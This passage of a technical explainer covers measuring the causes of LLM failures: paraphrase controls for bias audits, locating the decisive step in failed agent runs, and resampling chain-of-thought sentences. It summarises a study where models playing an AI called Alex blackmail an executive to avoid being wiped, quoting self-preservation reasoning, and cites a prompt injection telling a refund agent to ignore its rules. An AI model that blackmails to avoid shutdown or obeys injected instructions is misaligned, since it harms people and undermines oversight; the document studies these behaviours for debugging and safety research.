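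Repeated sampling accounts for chance differences, but paraphrases are still needed to account for the effect of rewording. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each prompt and tested whether the answers after each edit differed from the original answers by more than the usual variation between runs. They differed by more than that in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 12 of those 14, however, the edit had no significant effect beyond that of the matched paraphrases. The edited text did change the answers in those 12, but rewording alone might have changed them just as much. The two tests also use different statistics, and the paraphrase test is harder to pass, so some of the 12 may have failed it for that reason, though Yang and colleagues don't estimate how many.

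The reanalysis doesn't settle the comparison with people. Yang and colleagues collected no new human answers and didn't test GPT-4 or the medical model Palmyra-Med, which were both in the original study. Gourabathina and colleagues based their claim on answers from 36 medical students, and rewording of any kind could still affect models more than it affects students.

However, the measure behind the claim also has a weakness. Gourabathina and colleagues used mutual information, which is high when the answer to the original text is a good guide to the answer to the edited one, but can't be high when the answers hardly vary. A model that says "yes" to 99% of cases and never changes an answer scores about 0.06 (using natural logarithms). A student who says "yes" to half the cases and changes 20% of the answers, equally in both directions, scores 0.19, and so looks more stable despite being less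 consistent. The models in the original study did answer very unevenly, recommending self-management almost never and extra resources almost always, so this weakness may explain part of the reported gap.

Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that their style edits may contain artefacts of the model that wrote them. For the gender edits, they told the model to make "no other changes", but it may not have complied.

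### Whether the method can find a real effect

A test that dismisses nearly every effect may be too strict. To check this, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in the MedPerturb cases and asked the models, "Is this patient male?" The 8B model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the 70B model in 96%, and the effect was far above the paraphrase baseline on every measure. They also asked the same question after making the patient a year older, which should not affect the answer. On the 8B model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth, Kullback-Leibler divergence, just passed the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.046).

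These controls are extreme, and the effects a developer looks for usually fall between them. Yang and colleagues ran a better test using Bias-in-Bios, a set of professional biographies labelled by occupation and gender. They asked two Qwen3 models whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse. They expected the models to be less likely to answer "professor" for a female version of a biography.

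Making the person in a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.52 in the 8B model and by 0.49 in the 32B model, compared with matched paraphrases. If a model were undecided between the two jobs, a shift of 0.5 would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50% to about 38%. But the models were seldom undecided, since the log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 from one biography to another. In the 32B model, the gender swap therefore changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrases did. A developer who looked only at changed answers could easily overlook a consistent bias that might matter more in a less clear-cut task.

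Direction also matters for another of the team's results. DiscrimEval is a set of 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions with big consequences for the person concerned. Changing the person from white to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average in Llama 3.1 70B. Yang and colleagues compared this and 13 other changes of race, gender or age with matched paraphrases, and none had a significantly larger effect. But those tests measured only the size of each effect. If paraphrases move the log-odds up as often as down, while changing the race nearly always moves them up, the effect of race can be systematic even when it is no larger than that of a paraphrase. The researchers considered the signed regression less suitable here because every change starts from the same reference person, so whether the effect is systematic remains open.

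### What a null result leaves open

A paraphrase may change the meaning. A doctor could take "fairly intense" to mean something slightly worse than "somewhat intense", and a model that responds to the difference isn't necessarily making a mistake. Yang and colleagues point out that this makes their test conservative, because the baseline includes real effects of meaning and the effect of the gender swap has to exceed them. This makes false findings of bias less likely, but a hospital choosing a model may worry more about bias the test misses.

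The MedPerturb samples were also small. Suppose a gender swap and a paraphrase each flip 10% of answers, independently. With 100 cases and the corrected threshold of about 0.004, the gap between their flip rates would have to reach roughly 11 percentage points to be significant. The test would usually miss a model that treats 5% of patients differently because of their gender. Probability-based measures are more sensitive, as Yang and colleagues showed in simulations, but they can also miss small effects.

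A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. To support a claim of no important effect, an auditor can choose the largest acceptable difference and test whether the true difference is smaller, which statisticians call an equivalence test. Young and Matthews (2026) did this with 17 models in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, changing the patient's race and sex through explicit labels or names. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study was significant after correction, and they could show that every difference in the models' pain ratings was smaller than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. For decisions about strong opioids, their smaller study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, so the lack of significance there is much weaker evidence of no important effect.

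An auditor can also plant a bias of known size and check whether the method detects it. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models on job, loan and medical cases that differed only in the person's name, and none of 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. When they planted a disparity of 0.50 in the medical rankings, their analysis estimated it at 0.48. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.10 at 0.08, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.22, so the method couldn't reliably distinguish a bias that small from none.

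An average over many cases can also hide a real effect in one of them. The patient's gender could reliably change the diagnosis in ten of the 919 MedQA questions, and the average would not distinguish those ten from the 130 or so that change after any rewording. This is the most serious limitation for debugging, since the developer usually starts from a single failure.

To test a single case, the developer can write many paraphrases of the prompt. Suppose the probability of the right diagnosis stays between 0.90 and 0.96 over 20 matched paraphrases, but is 0.60 after the gender swap. If the swap were just one more rewording, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of giving the lowest of the 21 values. More paraphrases would make the test stricter. The result would apply only to this way of expressing gender, but the developer could repeat the test with other wordings.

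### Choosing a different control

The size of the baseline also depends on how the items are reworded. *Lost in Translation* (2026) measures how much bias scores change when the same English test items are reworded. The typical change was 0.005 when a language model reworded the items, and 0.019 to 0.030 when software translated them into another language and back. A measured bias of 0.01 would be above the first baseline but below the second, so an auditor should choose the type of rewording before seeing the results.

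When an edit inserts a word, inserting a different word in the same place is a closer control than a paraphrase. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) reports a test in which five models received the same inputs with "White", "Black" or "standing" inserted at the same point. The models' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose by 0.025 with "White" and by 0.102 with "Black", and fell by 0.008 with "standing". Subtracting the effect of "standing" made the other two effects slightly larger, which suggests that a matched control doesn't always eliminate an apparent effect.

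If a language model rewrites the whole text, its style enters the edited version but not the original. *RATE* (2024) deals with this by rewriting the text twice. To study the effect of length, for instance, a model lengthens a short answer and then shortens the result. The researcher compares the two rewrites, since both carry the model's style. In tests on programs that score the quality of answers, this gave significantly different estimates from a single rewrite.

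### Controls for the refund email

For the refund assistant, the developer can remove the email or replace it with an irrelevant one, such as the message about boot sizes, with the same length, sender, greeting and place in the prompt. The developer can also reword the original email but keep its promise of 30 days. The table gives invented failure counts for 100 runs of each version under three explanations of the failure.

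| Version of the prompt | The promise of 30 days matters | Any email matters | The exact wording matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original email | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| No email | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Irrelevant email of equal length | 2 | 19 | 2 |
| Reworded email, still promising 30 days | 21 | 20 | 3 |

Removing the email reduces the failures from 20 to 1, but that result is consistent with all three explanations, so this comparison can't distinguish between them. The irrelevant email shows whether the extra text alone is enough to mislead the assistant. If it isn't, the reworded email shows whether the failure depends on the promise or on something specific to the original phrasing.

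The irrelevant email could have an effect of its own, for example by leading the assistant to discuss sizes, so it's better to write five or ten different ones, typed about as carelessly as the original. According to *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), typos and missing punctuation can distort measured bias when a language model judges texts, even if the content words stay the same.

If the developer tests several customers' questions, every version of the prompt should get the same ones. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, rewording the instructions at first seemed to put Black applicants at a disadvantage of 0.32. But the two groups had been judged on different applications. When the researchers compared them on the same applications, the effect of the wording was about −0.01.

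One of the irrelevant emails could mention that the shop has 30 pairs of boots in stock. If the assistant reads that and still offers refunds within 30 days, the number alone may be misleading it, even when nobody has promised anything.

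## Tracing an agent's failure to one step

Suppose the shoe shop turns its assistant into an agent that can look up orders, read the shop's documents and issue refunds. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. A customer who received her boots three weeks ago asks for her money back, and the agent refunds her despite the 14-day policy. The log may contain dozens of actions, and the developer wants to know which one caused the mistaken refund.

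### Why a successful run can mislead

Another run in which the agent refused the same request may be a poor comparison for the failed run, because the two agents may have seen different information. Suppose the failed run began with a search for the customer's email address, which returned her order and the old correspondence about 30 days, while the successful run began with a search for the order number, which returned only the order. The two agents would then make every later choice with different information. The successful agent never saw the old email, so its refusal doesn't show that it would have ignored the promise.

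Single replies diverge in a similar way, but an agent's actions also change things outside the text. After the agent issues a refund, for example, every later search for that order shows it as "refunded".

The step that causes the damage may only carry out an earlier decision. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that receives a message with an embedded instruction to ignore its rules and give a full refund. The agent looks up the order (step 1), decides to refund it (step 2), issues the refund (step 3) and writes a polite confirmation (step 4). A developer who compares only the actions in two logs will notice the refund at step 3 and may overlook the decision at step 2.

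Later steps can also look worse than the one that started the trouble. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this downstream contamination. In one of its examples, a web-browsing agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. Its attempts to recover in the following steps also fail, and they are more conspicuous than the wrong click.

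### What counts as the decisive step

The idea of a decisive step, the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run, goes back to Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* In symbols, it is

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 0 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 1 }

Here τ is the original run, τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run that results from correcting step *t* and letting the system continue, and *Z* is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one.

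In Shah's example, correcting the confirmation message would not bring the money back. Deciding against the refund at step 2 or refusing at step 3 would prevent it, and the definition picks step 2 because it is earlier. Someone could object that the agent should have opened the policy at step 1, before it looked up the order. Careful people may disagree about whether that omission was an error.

The definition also assumes that the corrected run has only one possible outcome. But a run can succeed by chance after a pointless correction, making the correction look like the reason it succeeded. The same can happen after a useless edit to a prompt.

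The people who label decisive steps rarely rerun anything. The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) used this kind of counterfactual definition, but their instructions didn't require them to carry out the correction. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* that annotators have neither a perfect replacement action nor a way to regenerate the rest of the run. Such a label is therefore an informed prediction about what a correction would have done.

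### How often models find the labelled step

Zhang and colleagues used such labels to build Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Each label names the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error. The researchers then gave language models the logs whole, one step at a time, or through a search that repeatedly halved the log. The best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Naming the agent is easier because a system has few agents and each may act many times. Some of the labels were also uncertain, because the annotators had doubts and disagreed with one another.

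Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on both parts of the collection. The algorithm-generated runs average 9 steps, and the hand-crafted runs average 29.

| Model | Short runs: right agent | Short runs: right step | Long runs: right agent | Long runs: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
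| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 63 short runs and 28 long ones. If those counts are right, the best and worst step scores on the long runs differ by four runs, which is too few to rank the models.

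A method can also score well without analysing the failure. If annotators tend to place the decisive step near the start, a method that always guesses an early step will often be right. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confounding factor in these tests, so it measures how much a method improves on a guess based on position alone.

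### Planting an error in a successful run

Researchers can avoid relying on annotators by creating the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs made in this way, drawn from 26 existing tests. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, describe its filter, which keeps an injected error only if it turns a success into a failure. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a run that succeeded, and choose a step.
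2. Replay the run exactly up to that step.
3. Insert an error there, and let the system continue.
4. Keep the new run if it fails, and label the chosen step as the decisive one.

Replay restores an agent's run at an intermediate step and continues from there, so the failed run and the successful one share everything before the error. *AgenTracer* also produces labelled failures by replay and deliberate faults, but according to *Who&When Pro* it regenerates the whole run, so the steps before the fault may differ from the original.

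These labels have a firmer basis than an annotator's guess, but the failures may differ from natural ones in several ways, including which tasks they come from. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 software problems. It solved 77 every time and never solved 28. Those 28 problems account for many natural failures, but a collection built from this agent's successful runs would include none of those problems.

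An injected failure also has one main error by design, while Yeh and colleagues argue that failures in complex tasks often come from several compounding errors. The filter removes mistakes that the agent would have noticed and repaired. The injected action may also be off-policy, in which case a judge could spot it because it looks out of place, without working out its consequences. High scores on injected errors would be encouraging, but for these reasons a developer should expect lower scores on natural failures.

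Chance can produce some wrong labels too. Suppose the system fails 20% of its runs on a task even without an injected error, half of the injected errors are harmless, and each injected run gets a single continuation. Out of 100 injections, the 50 harmful errors all cause failures, and about 10 of the harmless ones are followed by failures that would have happened anyway. About 10 of the 60 errors labeled as causes, or one in six, would be labeled wrongly. Running several continuations per injection would reduce the problem, and it doesn't arise for tasks that the system always solves.

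*Before the Fall* tests small agents on tasks that include refunds and orders, and includes both natural and injected failures. It uses persistent injected faults to check that the replay software works. For each failed run, the method compares the chance of failure from an intermediate step with the chance from the start. If the agent was already likely to fail at the start, no later step explains much of the failure.

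### Learning what successful runs look like

The simplest comparison counts how often each agent appears in failed and successful runs. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes FAMAS, which ranks agents by how often they appear in failed runs compared with successful ones. An agent that handles complaints might rank high simply because complaints are harder to handle. Most organisations have many successful runs and few labelled failures, so some other methods learn only from successes.

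Yeh and colleagues instead train a small program on 100 successful runs. A language model turns each step into a list of numbers, and the program learns how these numbers usually change over a successful run. For a failed run, the program computes the numbers expected at each step and measures their squared distance from the actual ones. Steps with a large distance count as likely errors. In their tests, this method outperformed prompted language models, including GPT-5, and ran at least 200 times faster.

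But an unusual step isn't necessarily wrong. An agent may phone the warehouse because the order system is down, even if no successful run includes such a call. Conversely, if the shop's agent also reads old emails in its successful runs, reading one in the failed run will look normal.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues add that a collection of successful runs needs checking and goes out of date as the agent changes. Their own method learns from failed runs whose decisive steps are unknown. To counter downstream contamination, it passes part of each step's error score back to the earlier steps that step draws on most. With a Qwen model of 9 billion parameters, the method found the labelled step in 47.6% of the short Who&When runs and 34.5% of the long ones, compared with 16.7% and 10.1% for the method of Yeh and colleagues. The lower figures come from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' own test of a competing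 method, which was designed to return a set of steps rather than a single one. Their method also depends partly on labels, because they used labelled runs to choose some of its settings.

### Resampling one step at a time

Shah's Causal Agent Replay reruns the failed agent. For each step *k*, the software keeps the recorded actions before *k*, has the model choose the action at *k* again, and lets the run continue to the end. It repeats this many times and counts the failures. The effect of step *k* is the difference between the original outcome (a failure) and the failure rate after resampling. The software can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model from step *k* onward.

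The following numbers for the refund agent are invented. Suppose the agent decides to refund in 40% of cases, regardless of what happened in the order search, and always carries out its decision.

| Step resampled | Action in the failed run | Wrongful refunds in 100 continuations | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the order | 41 | 59 points |
| 2 | Decide to refund | 40 | 60 points |
| 3 | Issue the refund | 100 | 0 points |
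| 4 | Write the confirmation | 100 | 0 points |

Looking up the order (step 1) was harmless, but it appears to matter as much as the decision (step 2), because resampling step 1 also makes the agent redo step 2, and it then decides correctly about 60% of the time. Any irrelevant step before the decision would show the same effect. In another sample, step 1 could easily have shown the largest effect, so the largest effect can't identify the cause.

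Shah's solution is a rule called the point of commitment, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that is step 2, the last step at which choosing again could still make the run succeed. In principle, a developer could also separate the effect of one step from those of later steps by reusing the same random draws, but Shah notes that this is hard once the contexts diverge.

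A weakness of the rule is that its answer can depend on the number of continuations. Suppose that in 10% of runs the agent reverses its decision from step 2 and refuses the refund at step 3. With 10 continuations, 9 of them wrongful refunds, the interval for step 3 includes zero, and the rule selects step 2. With 100 continuations, 90 of them wrongful refunds, the interval excludes zero, and the rule selects step 3, even though the decision at step 2 did most of the harm in both cases.

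### When two steps fail together

Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose the agent gives a wrongful refund only if it misreads the delivery date at step 1 and skips a check of the refund policy at step 2. Getting either step right would prevent the failure, as in the earlier case of the email and the instruction to honour staff promises. When the model chooses again at either step, it makes the mistake with probability 0.3, independently of the other step.

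| Steps kept as they were in the failed run | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only step 1 | 0.3 |
| Only step 2 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |

If the developer keeps the bad action at step 2 and resamples step 1, the probability of failure falls from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. Resampling step 2 while keeping step 1 also has an effect of 0.7. These effects add up to 1.4, but resampling both steps lowers the probability from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Adding the separate effects therefore counts part of the combined effect twice.

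The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a shared result, avoids the double counting. It starts with every step resampled and then fixes the steps at their recorded actions one by one. The contribution of a step is the rise in the failure probability when its turn comes, averaged over all possible orders. If step 1 comes first, it raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.3, a contribution of 0.21. If it comes second, it raises the probability from 0.3 to 1, a contribution of 0.7. The average is

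(0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455

and the same calculation gives 0.455 for step 2. The two values add up to 0.91.

The continuation method in the previous table would assign these two steps different effects, although they contributed equally. Resampling step 1 also resamples step 2, so step 1 has an effect of 0.91, while step 2 has an effect of 0.7. Step 2 is the point of commitment only because it comes later.

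The Shapley value divides responsibility among the steps, but it doesn't predict what a repair would achieve, so a developer still has to be careful when using it to choose one. Step 1's share is only about half, but this failure disappears completely if the developer makes the agent read delivery dates correctly every time.

The number of combinations doubles with each step, so Shah estimates the values from randomly chosen orderings. A run of 60 steps would still need about 60,000 continuations, using 50 orderings with 20 continuations at each stage. Some combinations may also make little sense. For example, if the model finds a different order when it repeats step 1, the recorded action at step 3 may refund an order that no longer appears in the history.

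Shah tested both methods only on synthetic models, small artificial systems with known causes. In one with three steps, the software correctly identified the middle step as the cause. In another, with the two-step structure described here, it estimated the shares at 0.44 and 0.45. These tests show that the calculations work when their assumptions hold, but not how the methods perform on real agents, which have more steps that affect one another in unknown ways.

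### Measuring where a real agent loses its chance of success

Shen and colleagues used a similar procedure on real coding agents. They define *V*(*t*) as the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the state after step *t*, with whatever remains of its 100-step limit. The loss at a step is

Δ(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t)

and the decisive step is the one with the largest loss. This is a different definition from that of Zhang and colleagues, who ask for the earliest error whose correction would save the run.

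In the refund example with second thoughts, the agent's chance of avoiding a wrongful refund is about 0.6 at the start and after step 1, 0.1 after step 2, and 0 after step 3. The largest drop, 0.5, happens at step 2, and running more continuations would only make that clearer. Shah's software collects the same kind of data, since resampling step *k* is the same as continuing from the state after step *k* − 1. Comparing each step with the one before it removes most of the confusion caused by early, irrelevant steps.

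The main experiment covered 47 failed runs on problems from SWE-bench Verified. The agent had solved each problem in two to six of its eight attempts, so none was impossible or trivial for it. The researchers made 15,576 continuations, an average of 331 per failed run. They then asked four models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3, to mark the first mistake in each run.

Only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step. The researchers measured the chance of success immediately before and after 95 of the named steps, and at 64 of them it did not fall. Another 43 of the 162 answers that named a step chose one after the point of no return, where the agent's chance of success was already reliably below 15%. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also each reported a "first mistake" in 8 of 10 successful runs, so these judges readily report errors that don't cause a failure.

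The measurements could also help an agent recover from a failure. In a calculation based on the recorded runs, starting over when the measurements showed that continuing was the worse choice raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%. Starting over when the run reached the step a judge had labeled lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

Part of this disagreement comes from noise. Each side of a marked step had at least 16 continuations. With only 16 per side and a chance of success near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 18 points, so a real loss of 10 points would show up as no loss about a third of the time. The location of the largest loss was also uncertain. Only 13 of the 47 runs had at least 32 continuations at both ends of the interval containing that loss.

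Resampling can miss a mistake that correction would reveal, because it compares an action with what the same agent usually does. Suppose the refund agent always trusts the old email but then catches its mistake half the time. Its chance of success is 50% both before and after it reads the email, so resampling shows no loss at that step. Yet correcting the agent's reading of the email would prevent every failure. A judge who marks this step has found a real weakness of the agent, even though the step doesn't explain why this run went worse than usual. The measured losses are more useful to a developer who wants to know when to restart a run, but the recurring mistake may matter more to one who wants to improve the agent.

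### Running the counterfactual

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that reading a finished log cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. Their example is a collection of attacks on agents in which replies from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks. Since 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered their attack through such a reply, the 84.9% mostly reflects how the designers built the collection and is weak evidence that service replies are especially dangerous.

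They propose stopping the run at an intermediate state, changing only the history that the agent sees, and letting the same agent continue. They name four kinds of change, which the shop's developer could apply to the old email just before the agent decides:

- repair an error, by changing the email's 30 days to 14;
- attribute the same words to another source, such as a customer instead of an employee;
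- substitute harmless text of the same length;
- insert the misleading email into a run that didn't contain it.

The developer compares continuations from each edited history with continuations from the unedited one, keeping the order records and files the same. This measures only the effect of what the agent reads, and leaves out any effect an earlier mistake had on the records and files. If the agent has already cancelled the order by mistake, the order stays cancelled when the developer deletes that action from the history, and nothing in the history explains why. To measure the whole effect of the mistake, the developer would have to restart from a point before it.

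Yeh and colleagues argue that such experiments are impractical because they require extra computation and an environment that developers can restart at every step, which most don't have.

### Checking that the restored run is the same run

Replay also depends on restoring the agent's situation accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in an artificial environment where tools failed at random, 5% or 20% of the time. They saved a snapshot of each of 24 intermediate states, restored five copies of each, and compared the copies with the original run as it continued. The five copies of each snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 at the 20% rate.

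The snapshots did not include the position in the stream of random numbers that determined when tools failed. Suppose the stream makes the third and seventh tool calls fail. If the live run has made five calls before the snapshot, its second call afterwards will fail. A restored copy starts the stream again from the beginning, so its third call fails instead. All five copies have the same error, so comparing them can't reveal it. Saving the stream's position and restoring it with the snapshot made every copy match the live run. Rebuilding a state by repeating all the recorded actions from the beginning also worked in all 24 cases.

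In this experiment, a fixed program rather than a language model chose the actions and retried failed calls, and the final result never differed between a copy and the live run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp state that nobody has measured whether an inexact replay changes the behaviour of an agent driven by a model. The experiment shows that a snapshot check can pass when the replay is inexact, but not how often this leads a developer to blame the wrong step.

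A developer needs an exact replay only to claim what would have happened in a particular run. To estimate a failure rate, restored runs need only behave like ordinary ones on average. The developer can check this by restoring unedited runs and comparing their results with those of runs that were never interrupted. An exact match may be impossible with a hosted model. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent repeated requests with the same seed to one outside service, none of the four comparable pairs of responses matched, while a server they controlled reproduced all 34 calls.

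They examined several earlier methods, including Causal Agent Replay, and found that none reported a measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs. Shen and colleagues did check their replays by comparing each repeated action's output and the resulting files with the recorded ones. They could rebuild 70 of 94 runs and discarded the rest, so their findings may not hold for agents whose tools give unpredictable results.

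On the live payment system, every continuation that issues a refund would send real money. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools for this reason, and the shop would need a simulated payment system too. Replaying the recorded responses wouldn't be enough, because a resampled agent may ask for an order that the original run never looked up.

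## Testing whether a stated reason produced the decision

Developers can look for the cause of a failure in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act, but a reason stated there may not have produced the decision. Suppose the shop's agent issues a wrongful refund in one run and refuses it in another, and only the reasoning in the failed run includes anything like "Keeping this customer happy matters most". The agent may already have been likely to issue the refund before it wrote that sentence, so the difference between the runs doesn't establish that the agent puts pleasing customers above the shop's policy.

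A sentence in a model's reasoning can predict the outcome almost perfectly and still have very little effect on it. In *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025), a model decided whether to interview job applicants. When it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the applicant 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect on the decision because the earlier reasoning already led to a rejection.

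The wording of a step is also only a moderate guide to its importance. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes programs that predict which steps of a chain of thought can be removed. Programs that saw only a step's text did moderately well. The best ones, which used the model's internal activity with all the earlier text in place, were right at least 80% of the time.

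### Replacing one sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) test a sentence by having the model write a different one in its place:

1. Keep the reasoning up to and including the sentence, draw 100 continuations, and record the outcomes.
2. Cut the reasoning just before the sentence and draw another 100, so that the model writes a new sentence there.
3. Discard the continuations from step 2 whose new sentence means much the same as the original.
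4. Compare the outcomes of the rest with those from step 1.

Without step 3, a sentence the model nearly always writes would look unimportant, because most of the replacements would repeat it. The table gives invented results for two sentences from the failed refund run.

| Sentence in the failed run | Wrongful refunds with the sentence | Wrongful refunds with a different sentence in its place |
|---|---|---|
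| "An employee told her 30 days, so I'll go by that." | 90 of 100 | 28 of 70 |
| "Keeping this customer happy matters most." | 91 of 100 | 72 of 80 |

Replacing the first sentence cuts the rate of wrongful refunds from 90% to 40%. Replacing the second leaves the rate at about 90%, so the second sentence, which looked like a motive, made little or no difference.

Bogdan and colleagues express the size of the effect as a Kullback-Leibler divergence,

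D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(k) ln(P(k)/Q(k))

where *P*(*k*) is the share of continuations with outcome *k* after a replacement, and *Q*(*k*) is the share with the original sentence. The first sentence scores 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75, and the second about 0.0006. Like the Jensen-Shannon divergence, this score doesn't show the direction of the change.

The main experiment used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, the researchers analysed one correct and one incorrect solution. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt ("Wait, I made a mistake earlier") affected the final answer more than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation.

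An older method stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This method ranks calculations highest and can miss the sentence that led to them. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. The chance of a correct final answer fell over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 doesn't reveal that sentence's importance, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

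### Removing an idea that comes back

Replacing a sentence doesn't always remove the idea from the model's reasoning. If the developer replaces "An employee told her 30 days", the agent may write the original claim again two sentences later and still issue the refund. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully deal with answers the model could reach by several routes, and that they didn't formally examine how models correct their own errors.

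Macar and colleagues measure an idea's resilience, which is roughly the number of times they have to remove it before it stays away. They resample the text starting from the sentence that states the idea, then search the new text for the closest match in meaning. If the match is close enough, they add one to the count and resample again from there. They stop when the new text has no close match. They then measure the effect of the original sentence using only continuations in which its idea never reappears.

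The researchers applied this to a scenario in which a model plays Alex, an AI system that reads a company's email. Alex learns from the emails that the company will wipe it at 5 pm, that only the technology chief, Kyle Johnson, can stop this, and that he is having an affair. In some runs, the model ends by threatening to expose him. The researchers collected 20 transcripts that led to blackmail from each of four models (two from the Qwen family, a Llama Nemotron model and DeepSeek-R1) and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the outcomes into six classes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence by its function.

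Removing self-preservation sentences, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", barely changed the outcomes, even though these sentences look like a motive. The divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003, and at 0.003 no outcome's probability can have changed by more than about 4 percentage points. Inserting such sentences into the reasoning also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. In all four models, self-preservation sentences were the easiest kind to remove, and the idea stopped reappearing after about one to four rounds.

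Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing an email to Kyle about exposing his affair, had larger effects. The simpler test, which replaces a sentence only once, had given all kinds of sentences fairly similar scores.

Some of the larger effect of plans may come from how the stricter measure selects continuations. A run that ends in blackmail will usually contain a plan to blackmail, so keeping only the continuations without such a plan discards many that end in blackmail, regardless of the original sentence's effect. The self-preservation result is less vulnerable to this because a model can blackmail someone without writing about its survival, and because this kind of selection would tend to create a false effect.

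### Motives that don't appear in the text

Macar and colleagues found no evidence that self-preservation sentences have an outsized effect, but they don't claim to have settled whether self-preservation influences current models. A motive may affect a decision without appearing in the reasoning.

The threat to wipe Alex and an instruction to consider what the situation means for Alex's ability to keep pursuing its goals also stay in the prompt for every continuation. Resampling therefore can't show the effect of either, just as comparing two runs that both contained the old email couldn't show the email's effect. Testing the threat's effect would require running the same prompt without it.

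Macar and colleagues still regard their result as evidence against the motive. They argue that a model facing a complicated situation often needs to write down its goals and conclusions so it can use them in later steps. This argument seems stronger for a detailed plan than for a simple preference, which the model may not need to write down.

The same caution applies to the refund agent. The table suggests that the sentence about keeping the customer happy didn't affect the agent's decisions, but the agent may have a general tendency to please customers that affects them even without it.

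### Handwritten sentences and the model's own

Writing a sentence into the reasoning by hand takes less work than searching for one the model would write itself. The developer could insert "But does the policy allow this?" before the refund and see whether the agent decides differently. However, the inserted sentence may be off-policy, meaning the model would be unlikely to write it, like a reply written by the shop's staff.

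Macar and colleagues compared inserted sentences from four sources in the blackmail scenario and in one about whistleblowing. They wrote some themselves, took some from another model, and took some from the same model's reasoning in another run. For the fourth source, the only one that is on-policy, they had the model write many possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the meaning they wanted, such as doubt or concern about ethics.

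The off-policy sentences mostly had almost no effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. The resampled ones had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The researchers also looked at the text just after each insertion, and the table shows how often the model continued its previous reasoning.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
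|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| The same model in another run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

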